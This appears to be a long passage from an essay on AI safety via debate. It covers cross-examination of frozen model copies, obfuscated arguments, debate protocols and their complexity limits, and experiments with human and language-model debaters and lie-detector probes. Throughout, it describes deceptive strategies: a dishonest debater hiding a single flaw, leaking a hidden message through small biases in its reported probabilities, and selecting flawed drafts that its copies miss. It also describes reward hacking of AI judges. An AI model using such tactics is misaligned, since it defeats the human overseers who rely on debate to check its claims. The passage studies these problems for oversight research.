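Cross-examination lets a debater defend such a solution without writing it out. The opponent names two neighbouring regions, asks one copy of the debater for the colour of each, and shows the judge if they match. Asking two copies about the same region tests whether the colouring is fixed. If no valid colouring exists, every fixed colouring gives at least one pair of neighbouring regions the same colour. An opponent with unlimited computing power can find such a pair, so the honest side wins.

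Now suppose the liar's colouring fails at only one of about 10³⁰ borders. An opponent that checked a billion borders a second for the age of the universe would have checked about 0.04% of them. The copies would have answered every question consistently, so the judge would have no reason to doubt them. Cross-examination only commits the liar to specific claims, and the rise from PSPACE to NEXP also depends on an opponent with unlimited computing power to find the flaw in them.

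*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines a training method as "accessing" a complexity class if a person limited to polynomial time can judge in a way that makes an optimal model answer every problem in the class correctly. The person may still be unable to verify the answers. A commenter objected that we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time. If PSPACE contains such problems, as most researchers believe, no real machine can play optimally in these debates, and arguments about optimal play don't establish that the trained model is safe.

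A reply in the same discussion treated the complexity classes as an analogy, because they describe how difficulty grows, whereas people have fixed limits. The person replying could solve tiny cases of a problem that is hard in general but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy in theory. They also thought it useful to know what an optimal model would do, even though no trained model will be optimal. This reasonably supports using the theory to rule out bad proposals, since a method that fails under optimal play is unlikely to work otherwise. It supports cross-examination less, because an obfuscated argument depends on real debaters falling short of optimal play.

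Barnes and Christiano had not expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped that models would have clever internal representations that let them solve problems whose human-readable solutions are exponentially long, and that debate would unpack only the parts the judge needed. They later called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in a third class, MA.

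MA stands for "Merlin-Arthur". Merlin, a wizard, can produce any proof of polynomial length, and King Arthur has to check it in polynomial time and may make random choices. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, Arthur accepts a good proof more than two-thirds of the time and a proof of a false claim less than a third of the time. Repeating the check and taking the majority result makes errors rare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that MA covers arguably the most important cases for safety, in which a model proposes a plan and argues step by step that it will work.

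A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed a debate that shows what MA allows. Each debater writes out its complete argument in terms the judge can follow, reads the other's, and quotes a short passage that is unsupported or contradictory. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out and read in full. Under this rule the honest debater can't be ignorant of the flaw for long, because it can check every step. But the limit excludes the long arguments that recursion was supposed to help with. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols for debaters with limited power also rely on arguments of manageable length, and they ask whether some intermediate model could go further. A very capable system might reach an answer in polynomial time even if no human-readable account of polynomial length exists.

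### Rewinding a prover

Cryptographers have a precise definition of what a program knows, and like a frozen copy, it relies on questioning an earlier state of the program. A program knows a secret if an efficient procedure could extract the secret by running the program, returning it to an earlier state and running it again with a different question. A "proof of knowledge" is a conversation that only a program that knows the secret can reliably complete.

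A small version of a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how this works. The secret is 7. Everyone knows that 2 raised to the secret power leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The prover wants to show that it knows the secret.

1. The prover picks a random number, here 3, and commits to it by sending 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a question, which is a random number *c*.
3. The prover replies with the remainder of 3 + 7*c* when divided by 11.
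4. The verifier accepts if 2 raised to the reply and 8 × 13ᶜ leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

For *c* = 4 the reply is 9, and both sides of the check equal 6. One reply doesn't reveal the secret, because the random number hides it. But suppose somebody returns the prover to its state after step 1 and asks *c* = 1. The reply is 10, and both sides of the check equal 12. Both replies contain the same random number, so subtracting the second from the first leaves three times the secret. The difference is −1, which is equivalent to 10 modulo 11, so the secret must be 7, since 3 × 7 = 21 also leaves a remainder of 10. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the secret by trial.

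In both cryptographic proofs and debate, returning the witness to an earlier state prevents it from adapting its commitment to the question. An honest verifier in a real conversation can't rewind the prover, and if it could, it would learn the secret. Cryptographers imagine the rewinding to show that the prover must have the secret, whereas the opponent in a debate actually rewinds the witness.

The comparison fails because the rules require different things of the witness. Schnorr's prover must give replies that pass a check, which it can't reliably do without using the secret, and it fails if it says "I don't know". The debater with the two secret primes faces no such check. Its copies hold the factors, but they can answer every question with a denial that doesn't depend on them, so rewinding them produces only more denials.

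In debate, the challenger has to prove its knowledge, so an honest debater who says that an argument contains a flaw has to produce one. Barnes gave Filan a hypothetical example in which the dishonest debater exploits this by claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors and offering as evidence that its opponent can't name them.

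## Where cross-examination still helps the judge

Cross-examination pins down what an argument means, so it is useful whenever somebody can then find the flaw. It works best on ambiguous claims, where one or two questions are usually enough. It can also help with long arguments that have a suitable form, or when the developers can do more checking. Either debater may be the honest one in these cases, so "the arguer" here means the debater that makes an argument, and "the objector" means its opponent.

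### Arguments written out in full

A dishonest debater can't leave its flaw in an unexplored part of the tree if it has to write out the whole tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their simplest 2023 protocol on this requirement. The debaters disagree about the result of a computation, which may include questions for a person, such as whether a study has an obvious fault. The protocol has three moves:

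1. The arguer writes out the entire computation, step by step.
2. The objector names one step that it considers wrong, together with the earlier entries that the step uses.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step. If it is correct, the arguer wins, and if not, the objector wins.

An honest arguer wins whichever step the objector names. A dishonest arguer must have written at least one step that doesn't follow from the entries it uses, because the result would be correct if every step were. The honest objector finds that step by doing the computation itself and comparing the steps.

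Legal contracts are one of the intended uses. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so every passage has to be right. But a developer can't pay lawyers to read every contract a model drafts during training. Under this protocol, the lawyer reads only the passage the objector picks out and whatever that passage depends on.

Two theorems by Brown-Cohen and colleagues show what cross-examination saves. Both concern a computation that takes *T* steps, uses *S* bits of memory and relies on a person to answer questions of up to *L* bits.

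The debate in Theorem 5.1 has no cross-examination. The debaters halve the dispute, as in the prime-counting debate. The arguer states the full contents of the computer's memory halfway through the computation, the objector says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one step remains. The judge has to read every halfway state, so the judge's time grows as *S* log *T*.

Theorem 5.3 allows cross-examination and lets the judge look up chosen parts of the transcript without reading the rest. The judge reads the entries that one step depends on, which total at most about *L* bits, and an address of about log *T* bits for each entry. The judge's time therefore grows as *L* log *T*.

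Ignoring constant factors, the two theorems compare as follows for a computation with 2³⁰ steps, a million bits of memory and 1,000-bit questions.

| | Theorem 5.1, without cross-examination | Theorem 5.3, with cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| The arguer writes | About 30 halfway states | Every step |
| The objector names | The faulty half, about 30 times | One faulty step |
| The judge reads | 30 million bits (about 600,000 words) | 30,000 bits (about 600 words) |
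| Each debater's computing time grows as | *T* log *T* | *T* log *T* |
| Questions to a person | A fixed number | A fixed number |

Cross-examination saves time for the judge here, but not for the debaters. It saves the judge a lot of time only when the computation needs a lot of memory. In the prime-counting debate, the state halfway through the computation is a couple of numbers, so reading all of them takes the judge little extra time.

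Requiring arguers to write everything down also defeats some obfuscated arguments. A dishonest arguer can't show in full that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, because it would have to list more than 10³⁰⁰ trial divisions. An honest arguer can write out a primality test and the proof that it works. The dishonest arguer could write out the 1,024-leaf argument, but the objector could then check every leaf and find the false one.

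This last step assumes that the objector knows what the judge would say about each leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model assumes that both debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question, and they acknowledge that this may overstate what real systems can do. If a leaf depends on the 10⁴⁰th digit of pi, neither the debaters nor the judge can assess it, and writing it down doesn't help.

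The main drawback is that the argument must be short enough to write down, which is the MA limit in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their later work that, for a large change to a program, the arguer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate would let the debaters explain only the part in dispute. The arguer may have to find the solution as well as justify it, and a further theorem covers this case by counting the proposed solution as part of what the arguer writes. Another drawback is that the developers keep the objector running once the model is in use and trust an answer only if the objector doesn't point out a flaw, although no person judges these debates.

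### When people disagree about a step

The protocol above treats human judgement as fixed, but people often disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore built a second version, in which the arguer states at each step how likely a person is to answer yes. This version also uses copies of the debaters in an unusual way.

Suppose the arguer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it reports that 75% of people would find a clear fault in one study. The computation must continue with either "fault" or "no fault". If the arguer chose, it could report honest probabilities and still pick the convenient outcome every time. So each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, the computation continues with "fault". The result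 is evenly spread between 0 and 1 if either number is, and neither copy can see the other's number, so one honest debater is enough to make the draw fair.

If the objector thinks the 75% figure is wrong, it stops the debate. The judge collects human opinions on that one study, and the arguer wins if the share is close enough to 75%.

The amount of checking depends on how much the final answer can change when the individual judgements change a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*. If *K* is 1, shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The number of human opinions needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. The constants in the proof are large, though. With *K* = 1, the arguer's figure has to be within a sixth of a percentage point of the measured share,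 and the formula gives about 20 million opinions. A working system would presumably use much less precision. The proof also guarantees only that an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes a majority vote over about 65 debates.

### Arguments that random checks can cover

The judge sometimes doesn't need a capable objector. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument if checking randomly chosen branches would expose a flaw. This works if the argument is small enough for random checks to find even a single flaw, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless the argument has many flaws.

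Let *δ* be the flaw density. A debate that follows random branches to a random leaf misses the flaws with probability 1 − *δ*, and *n* separate debates all miss them with probability (1 − *δ*)ⁿ. An even chance of finding a flaw therefore takes at least ln 2 / −ln(1 − *δ*) debates, or about 0.69/*δ* when *δ* is small.

| False leaves | Checks for an even chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
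| 100 in 1,024 | 7 | 30 |
| 8 in 1,024 | 89 | 382 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 710 | 3,067 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | about 727,000 | about 3.1 million |

The second row is for the counting debate in which the dishonest debater claimed 8 items too many, and the last two are for the formal-logic construction at depths of ten and twenty. The figures assume that separate debates can end at the same leaf. A judge who never checked a leaf twice would need 85 checks for an even chance where the table gives 89, and 512 where it gives 710.

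Cross-examination helps less here than in the other cases, but random checking is unreliable without it. If the arguer can reinterpret a leaf after the draw, it can make any leaf the judge checks true on some reading. Copies of the arguer frozen before the draw have no information about which leaf will be drawn, so their answers fix its meaning. Cross-examination also lets the arguer write out only the branches that are drawn, which allows larger trees than the protocol in which the whole tree is written down.

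The judge's time and the computation grow together in this method, but the judge's time is a much larger burden. A person who spends two minutes per leaf needs about 24 hours for an even chance of finding the single flaw in 1,024 leaves, while the models only have to write 7,100 short rounds. At depth twenty, the person needs about 12 years of full-time work. A developer can give most of this work to a model trained to imitate the judge, but that model makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, a sweep of all 1,024 leaves produces about ten false alarms and, if the model doesn't miss it, the one real flaw. A person can check those eleven leaves in under half an hour, but a sweep at depth twenty produces more than 10,000 false alarms.

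Barnes and Christiano therefore expect that arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training, even if they are too large for a person to understand without help.

Asking a less precise question can make a debate more robust. In the counting example, the true total was 50,000 over 1,024 blocks, and a claim of 50,008 required only a few false blocks. Suppose instead that the question is whether the total is at least 55,000, and that the judge would immediately notice any block overstated by more than 50. The dishonest debater must then falsify at least 100 blocks, so seven random checks have about an even chance of finding one.

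Many questions can't be made less precise. The claim that a program has no security holes is false if it has even one, however many of its lines are sound. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments small enough or robust enough for random checks to work.

### Steps that depend on each other

An honest objector often knows that two claims can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If it can only give each claim a separate probability, the judge doesn't learn that the claims conflict.

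For example, suppose a man says he took the ferry to a Sunday meeting. His argument needs the meeting to have been on a Sunday (A) and the ferry to have run on the day of the meeting (B). The objector knows that the meeting was on either Saturday or Sunday, and that the ferry runs on Saturdays but not on Sundays. It considers A and B each 50% likely. A judge who multiplies these figures gives the man's story a 25% chance of being true, although the objector knows the story is false.

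Barnes and Christiano solve this by making each answer conditional on the arguer's answers to earlier questions. The objector now says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The judge multiplies these and gets 0%. The debate can then move to the objector's second figure, which the judge can check by looking at the Sunday timetable, without anyone having to find out when the meeting was.

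Copies of the objector also have to give the joint statement that claims A and B can't both be true. If the arguer asks ten copies which claim is false and insists on a choice, some will say A and others B, and the arguer can quote these answers to make the objector look inconsistent. If every copy says that the two claims can't both be true and that it doesn't know which is false, the arguer has no conflicting answers to quote.

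The objector can use the same questions to test the arguer. One copy of the arguer might say that A is 90% likely and that B is 90% likely if A is true, so the chance of both is 81%. Another copy, asked in the opposite order, might say that B is 60% likely and that A is 90% likely if B is true, so the chance of both is 54%. The judge needs only multiplication to see that these answers conflict. The test catches only an arguer that improvises its figures, because one that has prepared consistent figures will pass.

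The conditioning rule also fixes the arithmetic that made a sincere objector look uncertain about the 1,024-leaf argument. When the objector gave each leaf a separate 99.90% chance of being true, it seemed to give the conclusion a 37% chance. Under the rule, it can say that the first leaf has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true, that the second has a 1,022 in 1,023 chance if the first is true, and so on. The product of these probabilities is 50% after 512 leaves and 0% after the last, which is what the objector believes.

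But this doesn't find the flaw. As with the two top claims of that argument, the objector is certain only about the last claim, and settling it means settling the original question. The ferry example was easy because the judge could check the connection between the two claims independently of the conclusion. The conditioning rule therefore helps when the objector knows how the steps are related and the judge can assess that relation more easily than the steps themselves.

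The rule makes the judge's task somewhat harder, because the judge has to assess a claim while assuming others that may be false. It also creates a problem with the scoring, because a debater that says 0% loses an unlimited amount if the judge mistakenly finds the claim true. A cautious objector would say 1% instead. If the arguer said 95%, the objector would then gain 3.0 points (in natural logarithms) from a correct verdict and lose 4.6 from a mistaken one, so it would come out ahead on average unless the judge was wrong about 40% of the time or more.

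### When failing to name a flaw counts against the objector

In the RSA-2048 debate, a failure to find a mistake in the primality proof is good evidence that the number is prime, unlike a failure to name a factor.

The strength of the evidence depends on the chance *s* that the objector would have found a flaw if there had been one. Suppose the judge initially gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound, and the objector names a flaw whenever it finds one and never convinces the judge of a flaw that isn't there. If the objector names nothing, the probability that the argument is sound becomes 1/(2 − *s*).

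| Chance that the objector would find a flaw | Probability that the argument is sound if it finds none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 50.02% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

The first row describes an objector that can only guess which of the argument's 1,024 leaves to challenge. Its failure to find a flaw gives the judge as much evidence as checking one random leaf and finding it true.

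A reader of Barnes and Christiano's work asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest debater's proof about RSA-2048. If the proof is short, the judge can, and *s* doesn't matter. The objector's failure to find a flaw becomes important when an argument is too long for the judge to read but of a kind that the objector can search well.

Barnes and Christiano say that for cross-examination to help the judge, the argument has to match the structure of the model's concepts closely enough that the model would notice a wrong step. They describe two ways this can go wrong. Every argument that people could follow may be so unwieldy in the model's terms that the model might miss an error in it, or the model may be able to find errors but unable to convince the judge that it can.

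Cross-examination is a poor way to measure *s*, because a dishonest objector can have all its copies say that they couldn't have found a flaw. A developer could measure it more directly by planting one error in each of, say, 100 copies of similar arguments and giving them to the model before assigning it a side. If the model found 95 of the errors, an objector's later failure to find a flaw would raise an undecided judge's confidence in the argument from 50% to about 95%. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones and that the model tries its best. Some wrong proofs have stood for years, which suggests that real errors can be much harder to find.

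The debaters might instead argue about whether an argument is of the right kind. One proposal is to debate whether one side's argument is obfuscated. The reply to that proposal called this the obvious next step but expressed doubt that an expert could justify suspicions that come from experience. It added that debate probably works poorly for supervising knowledge that a model gains by finding patterns in data, and pointed to a separate method, imitative generalisation, as an attempt to fill this gap. Broadly, that method looks for human-readable background knowledge that would let people make the model's predictions themselves.

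This makes the proposal promising for mathematics and code, where a debater can often explain why one task is harder than another, such as why finding two unknown factors is harder than checking a list of multiplications. It is less promising for physics, where the reasons often rest on experience. A dishonest debater could also obfuscate the second debate, because the argument that flaws would be easy to find has its own steps where a flaw could be hidden.

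Misjudging how easy an argument's flaws are to find does more harm than not judging it at all. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, and the judge wrongly assumes that a flaw in this claim would be easy to find. The honest debater then loses for failing to name a factor. A judge who can't tell how easy an argument's flaws are to find should therefore draw no conclusion from the objector's failure to find one.

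### Small biases that recur

An arguer can also mislead without making any single step wrong enough to dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies this problem, information leakage, in the version of the protocol where the arguer reports a probability at each step. For example, an arguer might win honestly with the claim that a bridge is unsafe, while choosing and shading its evidence so that the transcript also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked about the cause.

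In the mathematical model, the arguer shifts every reported probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If the shift is small enough, an honest objector has no reason to stop the debate, and the arguer's chance of winning changes by less than 1.5 percentage points. But each round adds information about the message to the transcript, in proportion to the square of the shift, and after enough rounds the transcript reveals the whole message.

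The proposed remedy lets the objector challenge the average of the last *N* reports as well as any single one. The judge estimates the true probability for each of those rounds and averages the signed differences from the arguer's figures. Honest errors fall on both sides and largely cancel, so their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, while a constant bias doesn't shrink. The judge can therefore set a threshold √*N* times lower than for a single report and still accept honest reports.

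Suppose the arguer reports the share of people who would consider each of 100 studies sound, and overstates every share by 3 percentage points. If the judge asks 100 people about one study and the true share is 75%, chance typically shifts the result by about 4.3 points, which hides the bias. If the judge asks 100 people about each study and averages the results, chance typically shifts the average by only about 0.4 points, so the 3-point bias is clear.

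The proof covers an arguer that applies one constant shift. If the shift is at least 1/(*d*√*N*), where *d* is about 150 times *K*, the arguer wins at most one debate in 150, while an arguer that reports honestly for a true claim still wins at least 60%. With *K* = 1, a window of *N* = 256 rounds catches a shift of about 0.04 percentage points. A shift of about that size previously didn't hurt the arguer's chances. The proof doesn't cover an arguer that alternates upward and downward shifts in an agreed pattern, which would keep the average near zero while letting a reader who knew the pattern recover the message. The check isn't meant to guarantee that transcripts leak nothing.

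The drawback is more work for the judge, who has to estimate a probability for every round in the window instead of one. In the example above, the judge gives 10,000 opinions instead of 100. The debaters do the same amount of sampling per round as before.

An obfuscated argument is almost the opposite of what this check detects, because it has one large error in one place and none elsewhere. The author of the 1,024-leaf argument exaggerates slightly about every leaf, but on true leaves this brings its figures closer to the truth, so the check finds nothing there. It succeeds only if the window happens to include the false leaf, which is no more likely than finding that leaf by checking the same number of leaves at random.

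### Making the arguer find the error

In prover-estimator debate, the honest objector doesn't have to find the flaw, because the arguer has to find an error in the objector's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the objector to a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can ask for tests, and who accepts the code once the tests together make it likely to work. An honest objector wins on average, even against an obfuscated argument, with computing effort comparable to its opponent's. The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability by how likely subclaims are given other subclaims. The new definition uses changes in the probability of each subclaim taken by itself. Barnes objected in 2025 that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She argued that a judge could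 always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was to do this without also rejecting true arguments that look the same. Some of those true arguments still lose under the protocol. She thought it was easy to come up with things a model might know without having a compact, stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language it learned without example translations, though she allowed that such cases might be relatively rare.

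## What experiments with people and language models show

Experiments could test whether a debater can build an argument and then be unable to refute it, and whether an opponent can refute that argument after questioning the debater. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled test of cross-examination, in which the same models debate the same questions with and without the right to question frozen copies of each other. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from debates between people, debates between models, and tests of whether models can find errors or give away lies.

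### Physics puzzles

The human debates that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 came closest to the full method, because they combined recursion, questioning and debaters trying to win with wrong answers. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

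They had started with a more conventional plan, in which debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters and online workers judged the transcripts. The team meant to compare these judges with people who had read nothing and people who had read a single right or wrong explanation. But the workers rushed, and debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each and could interact with the debaters. The team concluded that if honesty had a systematic advantage, judges should be right almost every time, which would also be quicker to check than a small difference between groups.

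The judges had to be attentive but know little physics. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test that required candidates to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but their evidence was worked examples rather than a count of verdicts with and without it. The results also depend on the replay rule that stood in for frozen copies. This rule fixes the dishonest debater's position by agreement, so the results can show what happens after a liar commits to a story, but not how often a real liar's copies would contradict each other.

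The other substitute, a teammate who has seen only the earlier text, tests consistency more directly. However, the teammate has the debater's notes but not their memory, so two honest people may disagree just because the notes were poor.

The team had not systematically tested its argument trees on other experts. According to the reply that acknowledged this, people may not be naturally good at obfuscation, even if models could use it. If so, human debaters' failure to produce obfuscated arguments would be weak evidence about models.

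The missing test could be as simple as giving 20 physicists a tree with 30 nodes each, telling them its conclusion is wrong, and asking which node is flawed. If there is one flaw and they are all guessing, three or more of them will be right only about 3% of the time, so three correct answers would be fair evidence that physicists can locate the flaw.

### Stories that the debaters can quote

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers at New York University had two people read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

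Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 "consultancies", in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was correct half of the time. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or arguable.

They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They note that the OpenAI team used recursion and chose tricky questions to explore the limits of debate, whereas their own debaters wrote freely, quoted evidence and answered the judge's questions.

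The quoting probably matters a lot. An obfuscated argument needs many subclaims that neither debater can settle, but two people with the same short story can settle most claims about it by looking them up. If the dishonest debater claims that the captain never heard about the theft, the honest debater can quote the line where he is told. The questions required more than a sentence or two of context, but judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. A physics puzzle has no text to search, so the debaters may be unable to settle a subclaim however long they try.

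An honest debater can also miss available evidence, which happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts, or about 11 debates. This failure differs from obfuscation because a more careful reader would have done better. The researchers also warn that there might be a strong dishonest strategy that their debaters didn't discover.

The consultancies tested a form of questioning, because the judge could interrogate the adviser. Dishonest human advisers still fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, although careful questioning did get it in some other cases. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they caught it in clumsy lies. But these advisers remembered the whole conversation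 and no rival expert was present, so we can't tell from these figures what frozen copies would add.

### Debate between language models

The first results with models were mixed. In the New York University study, judges were 78% accurate with GPT-4 debaters and 80% accurate with a GPT-4 adviser. In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude 2 model to argue about stories hidden from the judge, and trained the judge alongside it. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so neither could attack a specific flaw in them. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Google DeepMind found no gain on closed-book questions, where there is no passage to quote.

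Shah and colleagues explain why it is hard to imitate a judge who knows less than the debaters. Hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact, so it doesn't reproduce the problem a person faces when supervising a more capable system. A weaker model may be a more realistic judge, but it may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

Training a model through debate has since produced clearer gains. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdict supplies the reward. A copy of the model criticised each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that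 the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long text. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain itself. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

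A spurious objection is the reverse of an obfuscated argument. The critic claims a flaw that doesn't exist, and the judge can't tell. Kenton and colleagues tested neither obfuscation nor cross-examination. Their critic read a complete solution and wrote one reply, sometimes followed by a rebuttal, and the judge ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

Some evidence suggests that questions add little. In preliminary runs for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy, so the researchers left it out of the main experiments. Rebuttals made no measurable difference either, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate. But the answers in the main experiments were computer programs and coloured grids. A program does the same thing whatever its author says it means,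 so questions that pin down meaning are of almost no use there. A fairer test would use claims whose meaning can be disputed, such as "the displacement increases".

Two papers from October 2026 did use ordinary language. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) ran 200 debates of three turns per side, with one debater assigned a true statement and the other a false one. If the contrast in its title holds generally, a contradiction exposed by cross-examination would do more to correct a human judge than to correct the weaker models that usually judge debates in training. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had debaters accuse different suspects in detective stories. Each debate had six turns for presenting facts, arguments and rebuttals, and no stage for questioning.

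A direct test would be fairly easy to set up, since frozen copies of a model are easy to make. Researchers could run each debate without questions, with questions to the current opponent, and with questions to frozen copies. Distinguishing 75% accuracy from 85% would take about 250 debates of each type at the usual statistical standards. The debates would have to include both ambiguous claims and long arguments whose authors can't find the flaw, because the theory predicts that copies help with ambiguity but not with obfuscation.

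### Naming the wrong step

Once cross-examination has settled what a false argument means, the honest debater has to find the flaw in an argument that it knows is wrong. Researchers give models almost the same task in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026). They show a model its own solution, tell it that the final answer is wrong, and ask for the one step where the error began. They also warn it that a mistake may not become apparent until several steps later. They use the step chosen by Anthropic's Opus model as the reference for comparison.

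Earlier tests such as BIG-Bench Mistake also required models to find the first mistake. *FaithSieve* (2026) applies this task to mathematical proofs and reports two separate scores. Binary accuracy measures whether a system can tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and exact accuracy also requires it to identify the first wrong step. A debater faced with an obfuscated argument would do well on binary accuracy but no better than chance on exact accuracy.

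*AgentProcessBench* (2026) measured a similar gap on records of AI agents using tools. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error in 65.8% of cases. The researchers suggest that one early mistake can cause many later ones, which makes the original mistake harder to find than its effects.

An objector in a debate may need to find the original mistake, not just a later result that is wrong because of it. If the arguer has written out a whole computation, a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake passes the judge's check, so an objector that names that step loses even though the argument is wrong.

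A model that names the faulty step two times out of three still does far better than chance in a long record, so by the definition used for obfuscated arguments it usually knows where the flaw is. But these tests contain errors that models happened to make, while a dishonest debater can choose which errors to present. It could draft a flawed argument, ask a copy of itself to find the mistake, and use the argument only if the copy fails. If its opponent is another copy with the same blind spots, the opponent will fail too. The number of drafts this takes depends on how good the model is at finding errors:

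| Share of flawed drafts in which the model finds the error | Average drafts needed to get one that escapes |
|---|---|
| 65.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

The debater doesn't need to do this deliberately. Training rewards whichever arguments win, so it could gradually favour those whose flaws the model misses. By this estimate, better error-finding makes obfuscated arguments harder to produce but doesn't rule them out. The figures assume that all drafts are equally likely to escape detection and that a copy that misses an error once will miss it again. The second assumption is too pessimistic if the opponent can make several attempts.

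Models are much worse at noticing errors while they are making them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four fairly small open models state their confidence at each step of mathematics problems within their reach. In 2,017 cases of faulty reasoning, the stated confidence barely distinguished wrong steps from sound ones, with scores from 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is chance. Even at the first error, the models reported 95.1% to 99.9% confidence in their solution so far.

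This fits the prediction about asking an argument's author which step it trusts least. Copies that make sincere errors would all defend the faulty step with the same high confidence, so the questioner would learn nothing from them. The same evidence is less informative about the honest debater, which reads a finished argument, already knows that the conclusion is wrong and can take its time.

Theron also found that planting doubt about correct steps made models abandon valid reasoning, which lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 percentage points. If a sceptical question has the same effect, a dishonest debater could ask ten copies of its opponent whether they are sure about a correct step and quote any copy that backs down. But Theron inserted the doubt into the model's own reasoning, and a question from an opponent may be easier to resist.

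A debater that can't name an error may still have information about it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) gathers evidence that a language model can contain information about its own errors that it can't use when assessing its own reasoning. A classifier that reads the model's internal states might then recover more than any question would. Training may also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after practice, and that the skill carries over to solutions by other models. In a debate between copies, however, the dishonest debater would gain the same skill and could use it to discard the drafts with the most obvious flaws.

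### Follow-up questions, lies and honest mistakes

Repeated questioning exposes false statements when a model has no settled answer, as in the examinations of GPT-3 and ChatGPT described earlier, but it doesn't show why the answer is unsettled. A model that makes up a date without intending to deceive may contradict itself as readily as one improvising a lie. A model that firmly believes something false can also be as consistent as one with a well-rehearsed lie.

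Detecting lies requires other evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) follows a model's statement with the question "Did you lie in the last message" and disregards the reply. Instead, a simple classifier called a probe uses the model's internal activations at the point where it answers yes or no to judge whether the statement was a lie. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest statements it clears, was 0.82. Two rewordings of the question scored 0.79.

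The researchers set the probe to flag about 1% of ordinary replies. If it also flagged 1% of honest statements in the test, a score of 0.82 would mean it caught about 65% of the lies. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 100 honest answers in a debate would produce at least one false accusation 63% of the time, so a judge could not treat a single alarm as proof.

The follow-up question itself may not contribute much. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), researchers added a scripted exchange after the model's statement, in which the user asks the assistant whether it responded truthfully and the assistant says yes. When the lie detector's training examples resembled the task, it performed about the same with and without this exchange for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Across other datasets, the exchange sometimes helped with Llama models and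 slightly or moderately hurt with Qwen models.

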